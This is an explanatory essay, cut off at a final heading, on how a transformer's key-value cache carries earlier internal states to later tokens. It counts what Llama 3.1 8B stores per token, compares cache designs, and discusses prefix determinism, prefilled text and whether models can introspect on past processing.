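# The key-value cache as a language model's route to its own earlier internal states

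## What passes from one token to the next in a transformer

The key-value cache stores intermediate results that a transformer language model keeps while it generates text. The transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-2, GPT-4 and most other well-known language models. It produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, and applies the same learned numbers, its weights, for every token. The weights do not change during generation, so they hold nothing about the current text. What the model worked out while processing earlier tokens therefore reaches later tokens almost entirely through the cache. How much gets through matters for whether a model can recover its own earlier processing, for instance when a user asks a chatbot why it chose a particular word.

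### A short sentence, step by step

In the example used here, a model has to continue the words "Fido is a". The example comes from *information flow in transformers*, an explanation of this machinery for newcomers by the blogger nostalgebraist. The sizes below are for GPT-2-small, a 2019 OpenAI model, and are from Pakniyat (2026), *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*.

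The model's software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. If each of the three words is one token, "Fido" has position 1, "is" position 2 and "a" position 3. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers, called the embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the position. Many later models instead encode position by rotating some of the vectors described below.

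The three vectors then pass through 12 layers. The changing vector at each position is called that position's residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. The stream can carry information about more than the current word, so at "a" it can also hold facts about "Fido".

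Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The query $q_i$ works like a search term. The key $k_i$ works like the label on a folder, against which the model compares search terms, and the value $v_i$ is what the folder contains. In the formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced with the transformer, the output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of values:

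$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, which is 64 in GPT-2-small. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with the number of entries. The fraction on the right is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the query at "a" scores 2 against the key of "Fido", 0 against that of "is" and 1 against its own. The weights are then 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the output is mostly the value stored at "Fido".

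The sum runs only over positions up to $i$. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this with a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. A layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called attention heads, and each head has its own matrices. GPT-2-small has 12 heads per layer. Another learned matrix combines their outputs, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

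The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes next and works on each position separately. In GPT-2-small it expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and maps the results back to 768 numbers, which it adds to the stream. The cache does not store the 3,072 intermediate activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, "a", into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For example, "dog" might get 40% and "puppy" 35%. A sampling program then picks one token, either by always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The scores can be divided by a setting called temperature before the softmax, and a low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens.

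Suppose the program samples "dog". It adds that token to the text and runs the model again for position 4. This run receives the token "dog" but none of the probabilities, so any remaining information about how likely "puppy" was must be in the keys and values at the earlier positions.

### Each layer writes before it reads

The order in which the model stores and retrieves keys and values limits what a later token can get from them. In nostalgebraist's picture, the model's memory is a series of blocks, one per layer, and each block has one cell per position. At each layer, a position writes its key and value into its cell of that layer's block, then immediately reads the cells of all positions up to and including its own, only in that block. It then moves to the next layer.

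In layer 1, the position of "a" writes a key and value that reflect only the word "a" and its place in the text, because it has not read any other position yet. It then reads the layer-1 cells for "Fido", "is" and "a", and this is when information about "Fido" can first enter its residual stream. Its layer-2 key and value can therefore reflect "Fido is a", so a later token that reads the layer-2 cell at "a" may indirectly pick up information about "Fido".

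A cell in a high layer reflects more computation than a cell in a low one, but later positions can read it only in that same layer, when they have few layers left. If the model needs 10 of its 12 layers to work something out at "Fido", the position of "a" can first read the result in layer 11. Layers 1 to 10 at "a" run without it, even though in word-by-word generation the result was already in memory before "a" arrived. Attention in layer 11 adds to the stream above layer 10 at every position, so a result from a high layer can reach the low layers of a later position only by influencing which token the sampling program picks, because the model then processes that token starting from layer 1.

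### One token at a time, or the whole text at once

Reading only from the same layer lets a transformer process all positions of a training text in parallel, though it looks wasteful during generation. A model learns by predicting the next token at every position of an existing text. Older recurrent neural networks had to work through the text in order because each step needed the result of the one before, which Vaswani and colleagues identified as the basic limit on parallel computation within a training example. In a transformer, all positions go through layer 1 together, writing their keys and values and then reading, before they go on to layer 2. No position waits for another to finish, because it needs only what the others have just written at the same layer. If layer 1 at "is" could read the layer-12 cell of "Fido", the model would have to process "Fido" from bottom to top before it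 could start on "is".

Training therefore uses the parallel mode and generation uses the sequential one. The two must compute the same function, or training would optimise a different computation from the one used in generation. Pakniyat proves that they do. When a token is added to a text, the mask gives the new position zero weight in the attention of every earlier position, so the attention outputs at those positions do not change. All other operations (normalisation, the MLP, the additions to the stream) treat each position separately, so they cannot carry information from the new position to earlier ones. Earlier vectors that enter a layer unchanged therefore leave it unchanged, and the same argument applies to each layer in turn. The keys and values from an earlier step are thus the same as those a fresh run over the longer text would produce.

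An experiment is consistent with the proof. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, had six small models, of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, each generate 30 tokens with greedy decoding, once with a cache and once by rerunning the whole text at every step. All six models gave identical tokens both ways. The rerun must do the same computation as the cached run, though. Most layers of Gemma 3-4B, one of the six models, attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. In a separate test, running it without a cache and ignoring this window cut its accuracy on a sentence-completion benchmark from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing.

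The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. In floating-point numbers (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the cached and uncached modes add numbers in different orders. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, measured the effect on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In a controlled comparison with 600 examples per model, 16-bit arithmetic changed about 1% of token choices and 32-bit arithmetic changed none. Their main result is that the cached and uncached texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of 16-bit runs on school mathematics problems. Rounding alone probably does not explain this. The gap between the two sets of next-token probabilities in those runs was about a hundred times the gap in the controlled comparison, and neither mode solved more than 6.6% of the problems, which suggests a problem with the set-up. The 1% figure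 is the safer guide, and it means that a cached run and a rerun can occasionally choose different tokens when two are nearly tied, after which they continue different texts.

### A saving of work that is also the model's state

Engineers keep the cache to save time. Without it, the model would process 1 position for the first token, 2 for the second and so on, or 500,500 positions in total for a text of 1,000 tokens. With it, the model processes each position once, 1,000 in all, although it still has to read the stored keys and values for every new token. In the short runs by Qasim and colleagues, those without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

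The cache acts as the transformer's state, much like the hidden state of a recurrent network, which is a vector of fixed size that the network updates at every token. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, showed that a transformer can be described as a recurrent network if the state at each layer is treated as a table of keys and values that gains a row with every token. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, likewise treat the cache as the model's memory state, which an ordinary model updates only by appending. Pakniyat's proof shows that the cache and the next token are enough to compute both the next set of probabilities and the next cache.

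Software can do without a saved copy of the keys and values, but a new token still needs them to reach earlier internal states. Qasim and colleagues call the cache "entirely redundant", and they are right that keys and values are fixed projections of the residual stream, which software can delete and recompute. Since the weights are fixed, the text alone determines what the cache contains. But recomputing produces the same keys and values, and the new token reads them through the same attention at the same layers. Oren and colleagues note that their argument holds equally for software that caches nothing.

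### Present, readable, used, reported

Information can pass through the cache without the model being able to do anything with it. For example, a patient's file at a clinic may contain a note of a penicillin allergy. The information is present once the note is in the file. It is readable if the doctor on duty could find the note and understand it, which would not be the case if a colleague wrote it in private shorthand. It is used if the doctor prescribes a different drug because of it. It is reported if the doctor correctly says what the file records when asked. A doctor may act on the note but later give another reason for the prescription, or may name the allergy correctly without opening the file, because the patient wears a bracelet that lists it.

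The same distinctions apply when the model writes "dog" but nearly wrote "puppy". The runner-up is present in the cache if the keys and values at "a" would have differed had another word come second. It is readable if a query at a later position could pick out that difference, and used if picking it out changes what the model later writes. It is reported if the model answers "puppy" when a user asks which other word nearly appeared. That answer could rest on a stored trace, but the model could also have inferred from the visible text that "puppy" is an obvious alternative to "dog". The four levels therefore need separate tests, because an experiment that settles how much of an earlier computation a later token can recover at one level can leave the question open at the next.

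## Counting what is stored at each position and what is discarded

A later token can recover information about an earlier position's computation only if the model stored it in the cache, so counting what one position stores gives an upper limit on what later tokens can recover from it. The count here uses Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives its dimensions: 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, MLPs with 14,336 neurons, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. Each head uses vectors of 128 numbers, according to *AQUA* (2025), a paper on more efficient attention that tested mainly on the chat version of the model.

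### One position, item by item

Take the moment when the model processes "a" in "Fido is a". In each layer it writes 8 keys and 8 values to the cache, each 128 numbers long. *RACE* (2026), a paper on cache compression, gives a general formula for the size of a cache. For one token it comes to

$$N = L \, H_{kv}\,(d_k + d_v) = 32 \times 8 \times (128 + 128) = 65{,}536$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads, and $d_k$ and $d_v$ the lengths of a key and a value. At 16 bits per number, one token takes up 131,072 bytes. A text of 128,000 tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes up about 16.8 gigabytes, roughly as much as the model's own weights. That assumes that the software keeps every entry, and some systems drop old ones to save memory.

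The rest of what the model computes at "a" does not go into the cache:

| Computed at one position | How many numbers | Cached? |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 32,768 | Yes |
| Values | 32,768 | Yes |
| Queries | 131,072 | No |
| Residual vectors entering the 32 layers | 131,072 | No |
| MLP neuron activations | 458,752 | No |
| Attention weights | 1,024 for every position it reads | No |
| Output of the last layer | 4,096 | No |
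| Next-token probabilities | One per vocabulary entry | No |

The software uses the query at "a" once, then discards it along with the attention weights. In the earlier example, "a" gave "Fido" a weight of 0.67. If a user later asks which word mattered most in choosing "dog", no later token can look that number up. The weight still had an effect, because it added part of the value stored at "Fido" to the residual stream at "a", and the keys and values computed at "a" in higher layers may reflect that change.

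MLP activations leave an even more indirect trace. A matrix maps a layer's 14,336 neuron activations to 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream, so many different patterns of activation produce the same addition. That addition affects the cache only to the extent that the key and value projections of higher layers pick it up from a stream that also carries the output of many other neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that transformers have far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first 31 layers contain about 108 neurons for every dimension of the stream that enters layer 32. Elhage and colleagues also found hints that some neurons and heads clear information out of the stream to make room, in which case a result could disappear before any higher layer projects it into a key or value.

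Layer 32 is the last layer, so the cache does not store what its attention and MLP add to the stream, or the next-token probabilities computed from the result. The layer-32 keys and values come from the vector that enters that layer, so the cache can contain a trace of the runner-up "puppy" only if the model had begun to favour "puppy" before layer 32.

### What a narrow value projection loses

At each position, the cache holds half as many numbers as the 32 residual vectors it comes from. The loss is uneven because keys and values serve different purposes. In one layer, the value matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024, or 128 for each of 8 heads.

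Suppose the residual stream had four numbers and the value only one, the sum of the first two. The streams (3, 1, 0, 5) and (2, 2, 7, 0) would both produce the value 4, so a later token would retrieve the same value from either. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the value matrix ignores at least 3,072 of the 4,096 independent directions in which a residual vector can vary. Two residual vectors at "a" that differ only along those directions produce identical values in that layer.

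The keys contain another 1,024 numbers, so a layer's full entry can reflect at most 2,048 directions. But a later token never receives a key, only the attention weight that results from comparing its query with the key, which is one number per head for each position. Keys therefore mostly affect which positions a token reads, and values supply the information it reads there.

A direction that one layer's values leave out may still be stored by another layer. In the small example, if the next layer's value were the third number of the stream, it would be 0 in one case and 7 in the other, so the two cases could affect a later token differently. What a layer adds to the stream stays there unless another layer removes it, and each layer has its own value matrix. All 32 layers together store 32,768 value numbers, eight times the width of the stream. Four layers with suitable matrices could in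 principle store all 4,096 directions of a vector that stayed in the stream throughout. The count doesn't show whether trained matrices divide the directions this way.

Later layers also have many more chances to pick up a result from a low layer than one from a high layer. In a 32-layer model, 27 later layers can pick up what layer 5 adds, and only one can pick up what layer 31 adds.

Qasim and colleagues draw a different conclusion from similar arithmetic. They write that in Gemma 3-4B the cached keys and values of one token take up 136 KB, while a single 5 KB residual vector serves all 34 layers. But their own equations compute each layer's keys and values from that layer's own residual vector, and storing all 34 vectors would take 170 KB, more than the cache itself. A single vector from a low layer can replace the cache only if the software reruns the layers above it, at every position,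 to rebuild the others.

### Sharing heads, sharing a latent and merging tokens

In the original transformer, each attention head has its own keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B, every four query heads share one set, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. Meta adopted it to speed up generation and to shrink the cache, which would otherwise hold 262,144 numbers per token. The four heads in a group can still attend to different positions, but if two of them attend to the same position, they receive the same value from it. Heads with their own keys and values could receive different ones.

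The effect grows with model size. Meta's larger Llama 3 models have wider streams but the same 8 sets of keys and values, and the width divided by the number of heads is 128 in all of them. The table compares them with GPT-2-small, whose heads do not share keys and values.

| Model | Cached numbers per token | Numbers in the layer-input vectors | Share of the stream's width that one layer's values can hold |
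|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 18,432 | 9,216 | All |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65,536 | 131,072 | 1/4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 163,840 | 655,360 | 1/8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 258,048 | 2,064,384 | 1/16 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reduces the entry in another way, called multi-head latent attention. At each layer, the model compresses the residual vector into one short vector, the latent, and caches it. When a later token needs the keys and values, the model computes them for all the heads from the latent. DeepSeek-V2's latent has 512 numbers, according to *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), while Llama 3.1 8B caches 2,048 numbers per layer. Qasim and colleagues cite a 93.3% cut in memory for this design. Unlike in grouped-query attention, each head can have its own key and value, but all of them are computed from the same 512 numbers.

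More recent models also merge tokens, so a position may not have an entry of its own. The models in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compress the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and keep separate entries only for a window of recent tokens. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) describes a version in which 21 layers compress the cache by a factor of 4 and 20 layers by a factor of 128. Once "a" has left the window, it shares an entry with 127 other tokens in each of those 20 layers. At a million tokens, the largest V4 model needs a tenth of the cache that DeepSeek's previous generation, V3.2, needs. A count made for Llama is therefore of little use for a model of this type, and anyone judging a claim about a particular model's cache has to start from that model's design.

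### A late result cannot reach an early layer

Each layer reads only its own level of the cache, so a later token has few layers left to process a result completed in a late layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. If the MLP of layer 24 completes a result at "Fido", the position of "a" can read it in layers 25 to 32. If the MLP of layer 31 completes it, the position of "a" can read it only in layer 32, and only that layer's MLP can then process it.

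Intermediate tokens do not help, because information can move to later positions and higher layers but not to lower layers. The position of "is" can read the result in layer 25, but it adds the result to its own stream above that point, so "a" can get it from "is" only in layer 26 or higher.

Information from a model's high layers can reach the low layers at later positions only through the emitted token. A token chosen from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 conveys at most 15.6 bits, whereas one token's cache entry in Llama 3.1 8B takes up about a million bits. A model that writes out its working passes information this way at every step. After it has written "17 × 3 = 51", its lowest layers can use 51, which they could not do while the number existed only in the high layers at an earlier position.

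DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an exception to the same-layer rule. For distant tokens, layers 21 to 40 of the 40-layer model read keys and values projected from the output of layer 20, rather than from their own layer's stream. Training can still run in parallel because all positions finish layer 20 before any of them starts layer 21. Parallel training therefore requires only that no layer read from a higher one.

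The exception removes the model's direct access to late-layer results from all but recent tokens. Each layer also reads a window of recent tokens, with keys and values from its own level, so it can still use what layer 30 computed at a token in that window. Once the token has left the window, the result survives only if the tokens in between relay it, one layer higher each time. These relays seem to carry little that DeepSeek's tests detect. The paper reports only a negligible loss of performance when the software rebuilds the window entries from the most recent window of tokens alone, which cuts off longer relays. When the model reads a prompt, it does not run most of the tokens through the upper 20 layers, so those tokens have no late-layer results to recover.

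### Janus's two routes

In a post on how information flows through transformers, Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, gives a higher estimate of how much gets through. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* describes how experimenters used a summary of the post as background material in a test of whether models can notice their own internal states.

Janus describes two routes for information, one up through the layers at a single position, along the residual stream, and the other across positions, through keys and values. Janus argues that values are not greatly reduced in size, so they could in principle make almost everything in the residual stream at one layer available to later positions. Janus accepts that this is not a complete record of the earlier computation, because the width of the stream limits both routes.

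The premise holds for GPT-2-small. Its 12 heads each store a value of 64 numbers, for a total of 768, which is the width of the stream. One layer's values can therefore preserve nearly all of the vector they are computed from, unless the learned matrix ignores some directions. The model rescales the vector before projecting it, so its length is lost. In Llama 3.1 8B, the premise fails at any single layer because the values can reflect at most a quarter of the directions. In the 405B model, they can reflect at most a sixteenth. Janus's conclusion could still hold for the cache as a whole if different layers store different parts of the stream, and it is most plausible for results that enter the stream early.

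Janus also counts the paths between two points in the network. If information has to climb $n$ layers and move $m$ positions to the right, in any order, there are

$$\binom{m+n}{n}$$

ways to do it. For one layer and two positions that gives 3: move both positions and then climb, climb and then move, or move one position before the climb and one after. For 31 layers and 10 positions it gives more than a billion. Janus suggests that such redundancy helps later positions reconstruct earlier states faithfully.

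However, having more paths does not increase how much information can leave a position. Every path out of "Fido" begins when a later token reads the entries stored there, and in Llama 3.1 8B those are the same 65,536 numbers for every path. Multiple paths can produce multiple processed copies, which can protect against loss further along, but they cannot restore a direction that none of the projections at "Fido" captured.

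A token can also read only a limited amount from the cache. Each head returns a weighted average of the values it attends to, which is 128 numbers however long the text is. The 32 heads of a layer return 4,096 numbers, and all 32 layers return 131,072. After 1,000 tokens the cache contains over 65 million numbers, so a later token receives only a small, blended selection. If a head gives equal weight to "Fido" and "is", it receives the average of their values and cannot separate the two.

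Janus's broader point, that the architecture lets a model access its earlier internal states, still holds. Even a quarter of a residual vector at each of 32 layers can hold a lot of information about an earlier computation, including information that the text does not state. Whether almost everything gets through depends on the model, and that claim is probably too strong for models that share key-value heads or cache a short latent.

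### What compression shows about the stored numbers

The 65,536 stored numbers may carry less useful content than their count suggests. Engineers trying to shrink the cache have tested how much of it they can discard, which gives some idea of how much useful content it holds.

In *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, Laus, Verdun and colleagues (2026) compressed the caches of Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B by a factor of about 5.8. Accuracy on tests of long-document reading, mathematics and general knowledge stayed almost the same. If the original numbers had 16 bits each, the compressed ones have fewer than 3 on average.

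The method works much like image compression. It runs the model on sample texts and finds a way to recombine the numbers in a key or value so that they vary roughly independently of each other. It then estimates how much an error in each recombined number would disturb the output of attention, and assigns more bits where the disturbance would be larger and none to some numbers. Part of the reduction in storage is possible because an error in a key matters only if it changes the key's match with some query, and errors at a token matter little if later tokens hardly attend to it.

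Keys can be compressed further than values. *SD-Cache* (2026) examined the caches of Qwen3-4B on 12 documents of 768 tokens each. In a typical head, capturing 90% of the variation took 43 of the 128 directions for keys, 77 for values, and 103 for random numbers. *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026) found a wider gap in one middle layer of Mistral-7B. Keeping the error in the values below 10% took 126 of 128 directions, so only the keys could lose many.

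The two papers' figures for values are closer than they look because the papers use different standards. An error of 10% leaves out only about 1% of the variation, while SD-Cache's 90% standard leaves out about 10%. Both results are consistent with the idea that the keys, which determine where to look, are fairly simple, while the values, which contain what a reader receives, use most of the space available to them. But variation doesn't measure how much content the model uses, since random numbers vary in every direction and carry no information about the text.

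*KV-PRM* (2026) argues that the cache contains far more information per position than text does, by a factor that grows with the width of the vectors. The paper estimates the cache's capacity by making the common assumption that the model represents features as directions in its internal vectors, then counting how many tokens it would take to express them all. Since the weights and the text together determine the cache, the extra content consists of results the model has worked out from the text, such as a judgement of whether a solution is correct. Those results may still be worth storing because working them out again can take a lot of computation.

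A small part of the cache can be enough to carry a particular fact. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) gave 11 models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships that the texts only implied. It found that a sparse set of key-value pairs, spread across the model, linked each name to its place in the family. This result concerns relationships stated in the text, which are obviously useful for processing later tokens.

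Compression results provide much less evidence about traces that the tests don't measure. Laus and colleagues call their method near-lossless because test scores barely change, but none of those tests requires the model to report its second-choice word at an earlier position. A compressed cache could lose every trace of an unspoken alternative such as "puppy" without changing the scores. The full cache might also contain such traces that the model never uses, so high compressibility is weak evidence that they are absent.

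## Working out what a cache computed from the text can reveal

A token's cache entry holds far more bits than the token itself, yet all of them follow from the text. By Pakniyat's proof, the old cache and a new token $w_{n+1}$ are enough to compute the new cache:

$$C_{n+1} = \varphi(C_n, w_{n+1})$$

The cache starts out empty. After the first token it depends on that token alone, after the second on the first two, and so on. At any point, then, the cache is a function of the prefix, which is all the tokens up to that point:

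$$C_n = F(w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n)$$

The weights are part of $F$, so the equation assumes that they stay the same. It also assumes that the computer's arithmetic is exact, that nobody alters the stored numbers, and that the software keeps an entry for every token, which systems with a rolling cache do not.

### What follows if the text fixes the cache

Deleting the cache and rebuilding it from the same text doesn't change its contents. If a company clears its servers overnight and the old cache held a trace of the runner-up "puppy", the cache the model rebuilds the next morning will hold that trace too.

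A random draw enters the cache only as the token it produced. The sampling program works outside $F$: it takes the model's probabilities, draws a random number and returns a token. If "dog" has a probability of 40% and "puppy" 35%, the program might pick "dog" for any number from 0 to 0.40 and "puppy" for any number from 0.40 to 0.75. Draws of 0.03 and 0.39 both give "dog" and lead to the same cache, so nothing computed from the cache later can reveal that the second draw almost gave "puppy". The model did compute the 35%, however, and that computation may have left a trace in the keys and values at "a".

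The temperature never enters the cache either, because the program divides the scores by it after the last layer. A model that reports its temperature can only infer it from the tokens.

The cache also does not show who wrote the text, because a model's own words and the same words pasted in by someone else are the same input to $F$. Qasim and colleagues make a similar point about the residual stream, which is that the output depends on the vectors at any given layer, whatever process produced them. They moved the vectors from a run on one task into a run on another, at every layer in turn, and found that the output probabilities did not differ from the original ones.

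### One unlikely word, sampled and pasted

Suppose the model gives "lizard" a probability of 0.5% after "Fido is a". In one run, the program draws "lizard" at random from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. In another, a user supplies "lizard" as a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it.

The software takes a different route in each case. As *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes, it computes the cache for a given text in a single pass, then adds one entry for each token the model generates. The results are the same:

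| | "lizard" sampled | "lizard" pasted in |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Three positions in one pass, then a fourth | Four positions in one pass |
| Keys and values at "Fido", "is" and "a" | Depend on those three words | The same |
| Computation at "a" | Favours "dog" | The same, though nobody samples from it |
| Keys and values at "lizard" | Depend on all four words | The same |
| Random number | One, which the program discards | None |

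The third row is easy to overlook. Even when the model only reads "Fido is a lizard", it runs the same layers at "a" and computes the same preference for "dog". Both caches may therefore contain signs that the model expected "dog" and, at the fourth position, signs that "lizard" was unexpected.

If the user asks "Did you mean to write 'lizard'?", the model gives each possible answer with the same probability in both runs. If it answers "no" 90% of the time, it is right in 90% of the runs with a pasted word, but it also gives that answer for 90% of the unlucky words it did produce. Training cannot teach it to tell the two cases apart, because its inputs are identical in both. Markers that show whose turn it is do not help, because they are part of the text and a prefill comes after the same markers.

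What remains is an inference from how probable the text was. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model wrote it:

$$\frac{P(\text{model} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{model})}{P(\text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{model})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{other})}$$

Adding the cache to the text leaves the left-hand side unchanged. If the two authors are equally likely at the start, and a person would choose "lizard" 10% of the time compared with 0.5% for the model, the odds are 20 to 1 that someone else wrote it. A single ordinary word like "dog" would barely change the odds, but evidence from many words multiplies. If each of ten words in a row is half as likely to come from the model as from a person, the odds against the model are about 1,000 to 1. A model could therefore be good at recognising long passages it didn't write, without any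 record of who wrote them. Experiments that ask a model whether it meant a prefilled word test this kind of judgement.

### Reading a result or working it out again

The cache can still help a model recover its earlier processing, even though it is computed from the text. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but a person who wrote them down yesterday can look them up instead of searching for them again. Similarly, a model that reads a stored result from the cache is recalling it rather than recomputing it from the text.

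A later token in a transformer can sometimes read a result from the cache that it has too few layers left to recompute. Suppose an earlier position in a 32-layer model finishes working something out in layer 26. A user later asks about it, and the model needs 8 layers at the end of the question to identify what the user wants. Repeating the 26 layers of work from there would take 34 layers in total, two more than the model has, but the later token can read the stored result in layer 27.

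Recall saves work even when the model has enough layers to recompute a result. After 1,000 tokens, a 32-layer model has run 32,000 layer computations, one for each layer at each position. A new token gets only 32, so it can redo very little of that work and has to read most of what it uses from the cache. But the earlier position must have computed the result before it was needed, and training encourages this only where it helps predict later words.

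Because the text determines the cache, a model's correct report of an earlier prediction cannot by itself show whether the model read that prediction from the cache or made it again. It could answer "puppy" either way, since the weights that made the original prediction can make it again. An experimenter can tell which happened by changing or blocking the stored numbers while leaving the text as it is.

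### Recovering the text from the internal states

$F$ maps text to a cache. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in a standard transformer, different prompts produce different internal vectors at the last position with probability 1. A function is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output.

The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. The function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because the operations in the model are. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights make an attention head copy the first token on which the texts differ. Weights drawn at random at the start of training fall in that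 set with probability zero, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not move them there.

The guarantee fails if, for example, two vocabulary entries have exactly the same embedding. Rounding can also break it. A residual vector in Llama 3.1 8B holds 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from the model's vocabulary conveys at most about 17 bits, so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible texts than possible vectors, and some texts must share a vector. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, and ordinary ones may never collide. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. The smallest distance in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last, far above the one millionth they used as the threshold for a collision.

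This can be true despite the losses in the value projections, which ignore at least three-quarters of the directions in that model's residual stream. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that a transformer's parts map some different vectors to the same output if any vector is allowed as input. The model is therefore not invertible in the strict sense, but it can still be invertible for the inputs that text produces. In the earlier example, the streams (3, 1, 0, 5) and (2, 2, 7, 0) gave the same value, but this causes no confusion if no text produces the second one.

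Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text. It needs the vectors at every position in one layer. For the first position, it runs the model on tokens from the vocabulary and keeps the one whose vector matches. It then does the same for the second position with the first token in place, and so on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2-small's vectors, in 28 seconds on average. The proof implies that the last vector alone would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to recover the text from it to future work.

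The model cannot run such a search at a later token. It makes one pass through the layers, with queries determined by its weights, and cannot try out candidates and compare the results. A difference of 0.001 is enough for SIPIT to tell two texts apart, but an attention head has to turn that difference into something that changes the output.

Informal tests by the blogger blbadger suggest that attention may carry little information about earlier tokens to later positions. The tests searched for an input that would reproduce a Llama model's activations at every position except the first one or more. For "The sky is blue", the search recovered most of the later words from the first layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, but not the first two tokens. It also failed to recover the missing first token from trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. These failures suggest that the later activations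 held only a faint trace of the missing tokens. They do not prove that the information was absent, because the tests used one search method on short sentences, mostly in the first layer. The injectivity result implies that the information was probably present.

Because of injectivity, the cache contains almost everything about an earlier computation in a very generous sense. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the cache and run the model again, which would reproduce even the discarded attention weight of 0.67 on "Fido". What a model can recover in use depends on whether later attention can read the information, which is harder to establish.

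### Whether a model can report on its past processing

The computation at each new token uses the same results from earlier tokens whether the software stored them or has just recomputed them. The cache is only an optimisation in the software, but that does not support the common claim that a transformer starts from scratch at every token and has only its own words to go by.

The argument is right on two smaller points. MLP neuron activations do not pass to later tokens, although a single MLP is only one step of computation, and a later layer can often repeat that step if enough of its input is still available. A layer can also repeat work it did at an earlier token. If the MLP in layer 12 recognises at "Fido" that the text is about a pet, layer 12 at "is" cannot read that yet and may work it out again.

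Even if a model can access its earlier internal states, researchers disagree about what would count as using that access. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In one of their cases, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, claiming to have read the poem aloud several times. They reject this as imitation of how people talk about writing. In another, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and judged from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They count this as introspection because the temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the answer.

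Under prefix determinism, the temperature never enters the cache, so in the accepted case it can influence the report only through the visible words, which anyone can read. In the rejected case, the cache holds results from the computation that produced the poem, so a report could in principle draw on them. The false claim about reading aloud is good evidence that this report did not describe the process accurately, but it does not rule out an accurate one.

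Comșa and Shanahan also worry that a report about an earlier turn may not come from the entity that produced that turn, since any model could take over another model's conversation and act as if it had been there all along. To reduce this problem, they asked for the text and the report in a single response. A turn break after the poem would not change its cached keys and values, which depend only on the poem and what came before it.

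### Whether an observer has the same access

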